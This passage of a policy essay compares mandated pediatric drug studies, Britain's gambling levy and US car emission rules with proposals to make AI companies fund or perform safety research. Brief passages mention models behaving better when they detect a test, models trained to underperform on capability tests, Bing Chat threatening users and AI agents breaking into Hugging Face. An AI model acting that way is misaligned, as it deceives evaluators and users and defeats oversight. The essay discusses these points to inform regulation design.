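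A company gets the six months even if its drug does not work in children, which is sensible because doctors need to know about failures. *Pediatric Drug Research*, testimony from Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reports that about 87 per cent of rewarded drugs had label changes. The studies had often found that children might have been getting ineffective drugs or the wrong dose, or having side effects that nobody had known about.

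Companies pay for the required studies. No reliable total seems to exist, but 300 studies would cost roughly $4 billion if each cost as much as the average cancer trial, about $13 million. In *The Dark Side of PREA*, an essay on a law firm's blog, Karst (2026) complains that the studies can make a profitable drug unprofitable. He cites FDA figures showing that companies have assessed 541 products under the mandatory law since 2012.

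The FDA also lets many companies skip or postpone pediatric studies. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report Finds the BPCA and PREA to be an Ongoing Success* (2011) reports that the agency granted 237 waivers and 131 deferrals, covering more than half of the applications in the period the auditors reviewed. Some of the waivers are easy to defend, since a drug for a disease of old age doesn't need a trial in children.

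#### Late studies and weak penalties

Many of the required studies are years late. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed the new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2023. Companies were due to finish 222 studies in children by the end of 2024. They finished 24 per cent by the original deadline and 55 per cent overall. More than half of the studies had their deadlines extended, by an average of 2.9 years. Of the 117 drugs involved, 64 had new information about children on their labels.

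Warnings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took longest to reach the label, an average of 8.3 years, compared with 5.7 years for approvals for use in children. Only seven drugs had such a warning, so the difference may not mean much, but it is what one would expect if companies hurried the studies that could increase sales.

Children's trials are hard to run. Few children have any one disease, and once a drug is on sale, parents can get it for their children without enrolling them in a trial. The law was also weak. Until this year the FDA could not fine a company for a late children's study, although it could for a late safety study in adults. It could send a public letter of noncompliance, but only after the company had missed the final deadline. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) found that companies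 had fallen behind on 65 of 137 studies and that the FDA had sent letters for nine studies. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late a median of four years after the letter.

The FDA could also ask a court to stop sales of the drug or seize it, but that would have deprived adults of a useful medicine to punish a delay in research on children. The expected penalty was therefore close to zero, even when the agency knew exactly how late a study was.

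On 3 February 2026, Congress allowed the FDA to seek fines, but the agency must first send a letter, allow 45 days for a reply and conclude that the company showed "a lack of due diligence". It still can't withdraw the drug's approval. Karst has already suggested that a company could avoid the requirement if it, or a partner, won approval for a generic copy of the company's drug, which needs no children's studies, and the company then gave up the original approval. He knows of nobody who has done it. It is too early to tell whether the fines will speed up the research.

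In 2007 Congress considered why it should reward companies for studies that the FDA could require, and it renewed both the law offering the reward and the law imposing the requirement. One good reason to keep both is that they cover different drugs. The requirement mostly applies when a company seeks approval for something new, while the reward can encourage it to study a medicine that has been on sale for years.

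### Gambling in Britain

British gambling operators' licences used to require them to contribute to research, education and treatment, but operators could choose how much to give, according to the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator. In principle, a company could comply by giving £1. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the donations, took in about £50 million in the year to March 2024.

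A compulsory levy replaced the donations on 6 April 2025. It raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, which seems to be roughly double what the donations raised. The rate depends on the type of gambling and is highest for online betting and casino companies, at 1.1 per cent of what they keep after paying out winnings. A minister told Parliament that remote operators, which are mostly online, paid about 83 per cent of the first year's total (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2025).

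Research gets 20 per cent of the gambling levy, or about £24 million, while treatment gets half and prevention 30 per cent. Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* reports that the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation and that the industry has no say in how it is spent. This independence may matter as much as the amount, because researchers who depend on an industry's donations have a reason to avoid findings that would upset it. Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy* reports that UK Research and Innovation is already using levy money to support a national research centre on gambling harm.

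The gambling levy is the easiest to check of the four duties described here. The Gambling Commission calculates each bill from figures that operators already have to report, and nobody has to decide whether a project counts as research. Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* notes that an operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence. Operators also can't meet the duty by relabelling other work as research, because their own research projects don't count towards the bill.

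The change has been awkward for the charities. The levy began in April, but operators had until 1 October to pay, and the government expected the money to reach services later in the year. Until then, treatment depended on the donations that the levy was replacing. In *Government response Levy on gambling operators consultation*, UK ministers promised to protect existing services and told operators to keep contributing during the transition. GambleAware announced in 2025 that it would close.

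The first bills were also imprecise. For most operators, the Gambling Commission multiplied nine months of figures by one and a third to estimate a full year, so an operator with an unusually quiet spring paid too much. If an operator corrects its figures after the invoice, the difference goes onto the next year's bill.

The levy has so far shown that a government can collect the money. The research it pays for is too new to have reduced anyone's gambling losses. The levy doesn't by itself give researchers access to operators' records of how people play, which are the best evidence on how gambling products cause harm. AI safety researchers outside the companies have a similar problem getting access to unreleased models.

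### Car emissions

Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, because the benefit went mostly to other people. In 1970 even the president of the American automotive engineers' society wrote that individuals would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so regulation had to shape the market (Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*).

In the 1960s, California required pollution controls only after several developers had shown that they had devices that worked at a reasonable cost. This gave carmakers little reason to move quickly. They said they couldn't be ready before the 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from independent suppliers in 1964, they equipped the 1966 models. The Justice Department later accused the carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled in 1969 under a court decree that barred them from sharing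 research on emissions.

Congress took the opposite approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which Equitable Growth (2016) calls probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history. It set emission limits that no existing engine could meet and left the industry to work out how to comply. Vinsel notes in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for a year if carmakers could not meet them. The carmakers asked for the extra year almost at once.

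| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress requires cuts of 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 models, and in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 models |
| May 1972 | The EPA refuses a one-year suspension |
| February 1973 | A federal appeals court tells the EPA to reconsider |
| April 1973 | The EPA grants the year and sets weaker interim limits |
| 1974 and 1975 | Congress and then the EPA postpone the final limits again |
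| August 1977 | Congress sets new deadlines of 1980 and 1981, and loosens the limit on nitrogen oxides |

To decide whether to grant a suspension, the EPA had to know what engineers could achieve, and the carmakers knew far more about that than officials did. The 1969 decree made this harder, because no company could say what the others had learned. Between 1972 and 1975, the agency held hearings and assessed the technology itself. It could also compare the companies' claims. Detroit's carmakers said the 1975 limits could not be met, but Honda brought the EPA a small car that met them.

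Most American carmakers chose the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system whose metal coating, the catalyst, turns carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. It appeared on most new American cars in the 1975 model year. Suppliers did much of the research. Corning, a glass company, developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold the catalyst. Lead ruins a converter, so the EPA also had to regulate the oil industry. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the agency required unleaded petrol in cars with converters.

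Assessments of the law differ depending on which limits they consider. Resources for the Future's *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, which covers the whole act, describes unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement stalled in the courts. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* reports that carmakers had met the interim limits by the mid-1970s and cut pollution substantially. MECA represents companies that make emission controls, so it has an interest in praising the rules, but both accounts seem right. The final limits came about five years late, and the industry probably wouldn't have put converters in most new cars by 1975 without the law.

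The size of the penalty may have contributed to the delays. A company could owe up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach of the limits, more than twice the price of a typical car at the time. Officials could hardly use a penalty that would have shut down the largest employers in Michigan, and the carmakers knew this. The interim limits were a good compromise because they gave companies more time but still made them install the new technology.

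Checking the result was simpler. Officials ran a car through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory and measured how many grams of each pollutant it emitted per mile, without needing to know how much research General Motors had done.

### Where AI differs

AI safety has no measure equivalent to a car's grams of pollutant per mile, since many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, as some cars have. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting whether an AI model is deceiving its users.

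The drug laws avoid part of this problem because they require companies to answer narrow questions. A company has to find out whether one medicine works in children of a certain age, and it complies even if the answer is no, so the FDA doesn't have to order a discovery. Some questions about AI are almost as narrow, such as whether a particular model behaves differently when told that nobody is watching, but why models deceive people is a much more open question.

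The FDA had 402 companies with open studies in September 2024, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Auditing so few should be easier, but a regulator would also have fewer rivals to consult when one company says a safeguard is impossible, and fewer independent suppliers who would profit from proving it wrong. A levy would depend on how a few companies perform financially, and some of them still lose money. The British levy is charged on revenue, so an operator owes it even in a year without profits.

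A bigger difference is how quickly products are replaced. The children's studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average, and many took longer. That is tolerable for a medicine, because the drug a child takes in 2026 is the same molecule the FDA approved in 2016. An AI company may replace its leading model within months, so a five-year study of one model would probably end long after most customers had stopped using it. Congress gave carmakers about four years to meet its first limits, and they were still making much the same kind of engine at the end of that period.

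## Could a law oblige AI companies to do safety research?

A law could make AI companies spend money or computing power on safety research, but it couldn't ensure that the research was good. Of the five designs below, a levy is the easiest to enforce, although the company that pays it does none of the research. A rule that blocks a model until its safety improves would probably give companies the strongest reason to do safety research, even if the rule didn't mention research, as long as officials have a safety test they can trust.

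| Design | Whom it addresses | What they must do | How anyone could tell | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Large developers | Give safety research a set share of money or computing power | Accounts, computing logs, published results | Auditors | A fine, if a law sets one |
| Levy | Developers above a size threshold | Pay a percentage of spending or revenue | Payment matches the bill | Tax authority or regulator | A debt, and possibly a sales ban |
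| Disclosure | Large developers | Report the money, staff and computing power they give to safety research | Reports match accounts and logs | Auditors | A fine for a false report, but nothing for a low figure |
| Blocking rule | Developers whose models pass a capability threshold | Improve safety to match | Tests of capability and safety | An agency or licensed testers | They can't train or release the model |
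| Moving resources | Developers whose automated research passes a risk threshold | Move staff and computing power to safer uses | Records of what staff and AI systems work on | Undecided | Undecided |

### A fixed share

In October 2023, a week before the first global summit on AI safety, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of publications on AI were about safety. *Science* published a version in May 2024 that kept the one-third figure.

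The scientists treated research and risk mitigation very differently. They wanted regulators to mandate incident reports, give outside auditors deep access to models, and be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems. They named no checker and no penalty for the one-third share for research, so it was only a steer. Their broad list of research topics included reducing bias and building defences against cyberattacks, so a company could count a lot of ordinary work towards the third.

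*Insurance Journal* reported that some companies objected to regulation because of compliance costs and the risk of unfair liability. Stuart Russell, one of the scientists, replied that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies. No government seems to have adopted the one-third figure. In the same month that the *Science* version appeared, the companies that made the Seoul commitments promised only to "prioritize" research.

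AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, comes closest to a draft rule. The group, known for its AI 2027 scenario, calls the ideas tentative and says it spent "the better part of a week" on them. Frontier companies would have to use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research that they publish, or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. This minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that companies would do little harm if they used all of it to make their models more capable. They would also have to use about 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers.

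The publication requirement avoids the problem of defining safety research, because auditors would check that a company had published its code and results without having to decide whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this computing power for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies also wouldn't want to use their newest code in experiments they had to publish, so the safety research might be less relevant to their best models. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some redactions.

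The two proposals start from different totals. The scientists wanted a third of research budgets, while the AI Futures Project wants a quarter of all computing power. To compare them, take a hypothetical developer that uses 73 per cent of its computing power for research and gives 6 per cent of that to safety. Suppose also that it applies the scientists' one-third to computing power:

| Share of all computing power | Today | A third of research for safety | AI Futures Project's minimums |
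|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 27 per cent | 27 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Safety research | 4 per cent | 24 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Capability research | 69 per cent | 49 per cent | 5 per cent |

The two rules require almost the same amount of safety research, but the second nearly ends capability research. If legislators set only a safety share, the company would decide whether to take the extra computing power from its customers or from capability research.

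Gan, the economist whose model appeared earlier, calculates whether taking computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In his main case, taking computing power from customers causes the smaller loss if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of it once the period of rapid progress ended. Cutting capability research causes the smaller loss if customers would get less than that, or if research already uses more than about 64 per cent of computing power. He cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of computing costs were for purposes other than serving paying customers. These results depend on assumed risks, but they suggest that a law should limit capability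 research as well as set a minimum for safety.

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose such rules today with little preparation. But a reader commenting on its post points out that no existing statute explicitly mentions computing shares or capability caps, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

### A levy for independent research

A levy would make companies pay for safety research done by others. New York already charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them, but not for research. Gan notes that, at the end of a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk, the economist Charles Jones asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, should fund safety research.

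A 1 per cent levy on a developer that spends $30 billion a year would raise $300 million a year. That is more than three times the £66 million (very roughly $90 million) yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and about 20 times what its American counterpart, CAISI, has this year. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. A 0.28 per cent levy on the same developer would raise that much.

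There may not be enough good researchers to spend the money well at first. $300 million would pay for 200 projects a year at the first-round cap in DARPA's AI Forge programme, but that programme drew fewer than 130 expressions of interest. Starting with a lower rate and raising it over several years would give universities time to train people.

Officials could check that developers had paid the levy without judging any research, as they do with the British gambling levy. They would still have to choose what to tax. A 1 per cent levy on all spending would also make safety research 1 per cent more expensive. If safety research were exempt, every developer would have a reason to relabel other work, and officials would have to decide what counts as safety research. A small levy without exemptions is probably better. A levy on revenue would not tax spending on safety research, but it would collect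 little from a new developer that spends billions before it has many customers.

A levy also doesn't require a company to keep its own safety team. A company might even cut that team and argue that it already pays for research elsewhere. Some research needs the people who train the models, so a levy can't fully replace work inside the companies. Legislators would also have to give the outside researchers access to unreleased models, because funding alone wouldn't provide it.

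### Compulsory disclosure of research effort

A disclosure law could require every large developer to report how much money, staff time and computing power it gives to safety research, using the same definitions each year. A company would face a fine for filing nothing or lying, but only embarrassment for truthfully reporting 1 per cent.

None of the main American proposals would have companies report these figures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the Institute for Progress plan by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists five kinds of information that companies should share, including how far they have automated their research and how they manage the risks. It opposes a legal duty to disclose most of this information and would limit legal mandates to information related to risk management. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require a risk report at least every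 six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, but the requirements listed in that article don't include disclosing a company's spending on safety research.

Companies might say these figures would help their competitors. Fist and colleagues think this concern is manageable for the information they want, since frontier companies probably know most of the industry's technical measurements already. They would have the most sensitive details go only to the government. The share of computing power given to safety research seems less sensitive than a training method, because knowing it wouldn't give a rival a technique to copy.

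A company can also satisfy the wording of a law without serving its purpose. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy. thezvi also doubts that any rules for risk reports could stop a determined company from gaming them. Numbers are a little harder to game than prose if auditors can compare them with computing logs.

A much stronger version would have companies disclose the research itself. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Outsiders could then judge the quality of the work as well as the amount, but thieves and foreign governments could also get access to it.

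Disclosure wouldn't make a company do more safety research. But officials would need the figures companies disclose to enforce a fixed share for safety research, and a few years of reports would show them what share is realistic.

### Blocking a model until safety improves

Two senior figures at AI companies proposed limits on development in November 2026. Both proposals would require a company to show that it could understand, monitor or secure its models well enough before continuing development, but neither specifies how much safety research the company must do.

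#### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and "pacing the frontier". The risk assessments would cover models that a company trains or uses internally as well as those it sells, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would do the testing.

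The pacing principle matters most for research. It would stop companies from training or releasing models past certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A company that failed to make those improvements would lose the use of its new model, which would usually be a far bigger loss than the state fines.

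Anthropic's framework from June gives a better idea of whom such a law might cover. According to The Decoder, its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test is sensible because, unlike California's revenue test, it would catch a rich new company before it has many customers.

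The speed limit would keep a company from using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one for 60 to 90 days. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

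The wait gives safety researchers more time, but companies don't have to use it. Amodei made the same distinction in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if "we used that time to advance alignment" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. For the sake of argument, he supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI systems can improve themselves. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days if each wait lasted the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for a law. The actual delay would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each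 wait.

The exemption for safety work is also a weak point. If a company may use its new model for safety research from the first day, it has a reason to label other research as safety research, and an auditor again has to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project, which would make companies wait about nine months, suggests either dropping exemptions that prove too easy to game or allowing safety research only under the publication rule.

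#### Pachocki's common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable their models become, and on what they must achieve before they cross it. One of his measures is *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its results as log-perplexity:

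*L* = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower *L* means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−*L*) gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the right token. The log-perplexities come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026):

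| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 per cent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 per cent |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47 per cent |
| Where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent |

The last row is a forecast, not the limit Pachocki wants, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out. Small differences on this scale matter a great deal, so the scale is hard to use in a law. OpenAI took the measurements on its own private code, and a company with easier test texts would get a different number for an equally capable model. A company can also make a model more capable after initial training without lowering its perplexity, for example by having it reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledges these problems and wants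 to combine perplexity with other measures.

His example of a milestone is unusually close to a research requirement. Developers would stay below the limit until they had, for example, a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Somebody has to invent that successor, so the limit would work like the car emission standards that no existing engine could meet. But each developer might wait for a rival to pay for the invention, especially if it expected the rival to publish the results.

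Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants "an industry standard that specifies a first limit on development", according to NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity'* (2026). For now, that limit would be a promise between companies. Sam Altman backed him, but no other developer seems to have agreed. In September, Pachocki called for mandatory rules that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

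#### Why this could lead to research

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $500 million a month, but it fails a safety test required for release. If a $300 million research project would get the model through the test two months sooner, the project is worth $1 billion to the company. The company would pay for it even if no customer cared about the research. Relabelling product testing as safety research wouldn't help, because the model would still fail. As with a prize, officials would only have to judge the result.

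All of this depends on the test. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of unsafe models, and a company submits five slightly different versions of an unsafe model. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The company may not mean to cheat, since adjusting a model until it passes is a normal way to fix it. A regulator would have to count attempts, keep some tests secret and change them often.

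Bengio and colleagues warn that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. Companies could also train a model to do badly on a capability test to keep it below the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for signs of it. The phrase "corresponding improvements" is also a problem because there is no agreed way to decide how much safety makes up for a given gain in hacking ability.

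The AI Futures Project would replace separate scores with a single estimate of risk. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might cap it at 1 per cent a month. Even that cap is very high, because three companies each running a 1 per cent risk every month would together have about a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. A government could also abuse the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

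The group admits that a monthly cap may do too little for long-term alignment research. A company close to the cap will pay for whatever lowers next month's estimate, such as better monitoring, but has much less reason to fund a ten-year attempt to understand why models deceive people. A blocking rule would therefore probably need public grants or a levy alongside it.

### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

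In August 2026, the Institute for Progress responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to prepare to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. The institute proposed that experts first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, to defences such as better biosecurity, or to selling and applying existing AI.

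Because of the last option, this isn't really a duty to do safety research. A company could comply fully by moving every freed chip to serving customers, which would also earn it more money. It would probably do that unless the government paid more for research. The report mentions "incentivizing" but doesn't specify a subsidy or penalty, and it leaves open whether the government should try to influence where the resources go.

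The Institute for Progress isn't sure that automated research will speed up progress very much, so its plan is cautious and favors measures that impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears. It also wants to avoid putting careful companies at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse. These are good criteria for choosing a first step, but the resulting plan is for getting ready and doesn't yet oblige anyone to change their research.

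Several of the preparations would help enforce the other designs. The think tank wants CAISI and industry to develop ways of verifying what computers are doing, and to build a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. If this technology worked, an auditor could check a company's computing share or a waiting period while relying much less on the company's own records.

### When a duty falls on only one company

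Many AI products involve two companies. One trains a general model, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a study now in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, uses game theory to model a law that sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. It finds that a weak rule on the second company alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

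In an invented example, the model developer contributes 6 units of safety without a law and the medical software company contributes 4, for a total of 10. A law then requires the software company to ensure that the finished product reaches 9. The developer knows that its customer must make up any shortfall, so it cuts its contribution to 3. The software company raises its own to 6 to comply, and the total falls from 10 to 9.

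In one case in the study, three companies adapted the same AI model, and this happened in two of the three markets. Suitable minimums for both layers avoided it, because each company knew that the other had to contribute. In some versions of the study's model, the product then became safer and better, and both companies made more money, according to *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article by one of the researchers. He stresses that the study's model doesn't measure any existing law.

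The study is about investment in safety generally, but the same reasoning should apply to research. A hospital software company can test how a model handles medical notes, but it usually can't study how the developer trained it. If only the software company has a duty, the developer may not do the research, and nobody else can. The five designs above mostly put the duty on the developer, which is the right place for research on the model itself.

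### Objections

#### Large companies might benefit

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier developers lets established companies with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Size thresholds partly address this, because a small start-up would have no duties until it grew. The problem is worse for a company that has just crossed the threshold. A levy or fixed share rises with its spending, but a failed safety test could stop its only important model, whereas Google could still earn money from search if one of its models failed.

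A common capability limit could have the opposite effect. If every developer had to stop at the same point, the leader's rivals would catch up. That would be good for competition, but it would also mean more companies had models just below the limit.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI and little about controlling officials who could shut it down. This is a stronger objection to rules that let officials block AI than to a levy, under which they only collect money at a fixed rate.

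#### Companies might do token research

A company that must use a quarter of its computing power on safety could comply by running a well-known experiment on a much larger scale and publishing the result, even if other scientists learned almost nothing from it. Publication would at least let those scientists point this out. The risk is greatest if the share rises quickly. A company that went from spending 6 per cent of its research computing on safety to spending a third would need to find useful safety work for more than five times as much computing, probably with many of the same researchers.

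More research may not solve the biggest problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says important research on managing risk remains to be done, but doesn't claim that scientific progress is sufficient or even the main bottleneck. If companies already know of safeguards and don't use them, a legal duty to mitigate risk would help more than further research.

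#### Thresholds might be wrong

A threshold that is too low delays harmless models, and one that is too high takes effect only after the damage is done. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer operations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the thresholds reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with ones based on capability. Bengio and colleagues suggested rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Legislators who disagree about the future can still agree on what to do if a particular ability appears, but such rules again rely on good tests.

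#### Other countries might catch up

President Trump has argued for looser rules because China might otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom. Amodei would instead combine rules at home with tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass three bills on the subject.

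Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and each new generation of models would bring another wait. The loss would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on American progress. The AI Futures Project argues that they do to some extent, because a delay would leave them with weaker American models to learn from or steal. A levy would cause very little delay, so this objection hardly applies to it.

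Critics on the other side think even blocking rules are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Enforcing a ban would also require a test that lets officials recognise such a system before a company finishes building it.

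## Should governments steer first or regulate first?

Some writers on AI policy want governments to pay for safety research now and pass binding rules once scientists know what to require. Others want rules straight away, starting with duties to disclose information. The record since 2024 partly supports both sides. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks became law in Europe, California and New York within two years, as supporters of steering would hope. But no legislature turned the companies' promises to do safety research into law, and Britain's planned law still hasn't appeared.

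### The case for steering first

Arbel argues that lawmakers don't yet know enough to justify more than a few requirements, such as not releasing models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. He thinks nobody has found the AI equivalent of the three-point seat belt. Volvo made that belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars, and a law passed in 1955 would probably have required a worse one.

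He also thinks incentives can pass when mandates can't, because no senator has to argue for restricting American companies. The research would give later regulators better tests and established practices. Courts could treat those practices as the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence suits against developers, so a steer might gain some legal force without a new statute.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, made a similar case when the public was paying little attention to AI. He wanted governments to use that time to build a Global Alignment Fund. He roughly estimated that the world was spending less than $400 million a year on alignment research, and calculated that the total would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes gave 1 per cent of their public research budgets. The calculation works if those countries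 spend about 3 per cent of their combined GDP of $60 trillion on research and governments pay a fifth of that, because 1 per cent of the governments' share would be $3.6 billion. Fox thinks even failure would be useful, because policymakers would learn that a serious attempt to solve alignment had not worked.

Fox's case depends on public indifference, which has weakened. He expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 16 months later, and legislators in Washington and London have since proposed stricter rules. He also warned that companies had reason to use the quiet period to make themselves harder to regulate, as economies and armies came to depend on their systems. That is a good reason to fund research while rules can't pass, but not to postpone rules that could.

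### The case for regulating now

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) agrees that evidence matters but objects to making all regulation wait for it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released its Bing Chat chatbot, which sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also warn companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in court, so a cautious company has a reason to document fewer dangers unless it has a duty to document them.

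Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what a company may do, from process rules, which require it to record and report what it does. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive rules, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. Their 15 regulatory goals include a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and records of computing use. The computing records could help measure safety research if regulators asked what each job was for, as well as how much computing it used and where it ran.

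Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside a similar passage from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The resemblance shows that the argument is easy to misuse, but not that it is wrong about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

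The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by 17 researchers, partly because five of them had undisclosed links to companies that AI rules might affect. But those researchers wanted strong evidence before "highly committal" policy, and a duty to file reports hardly fits that description. Both sides also cite the same finding, that many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. Arbel takes it as a sign that officials don't yet know what to require, while Casper and colleagues infer that officials can't rely on the evidence researchers happen to produce.

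California followed something like this distinction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, asking for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. The demand for evidence delayed and weakened the law but didn't prevent it.

Casper and colleagues may underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, warn that badly designed registration and disclosure rules could burden research and favour large companies. One rough measure of the burden is how often developers delay or withhold models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that found this happened with 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the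 United States. Britain has no frontier AI law to explain its figure, so the four-point gap is a better guide to the effect of Europe's extra rules than the full EU figure, though it may also reflect laws on privacy and competition.

There is also little public proof yet that disclosure duties produce the missing evidence. Most of what outsiders know about this year's break-ins came from the companies' statements and from evaluators they invited. California's developers send some reports to the state confidentially, so officials may know more than the public does.

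### The White House's reasons

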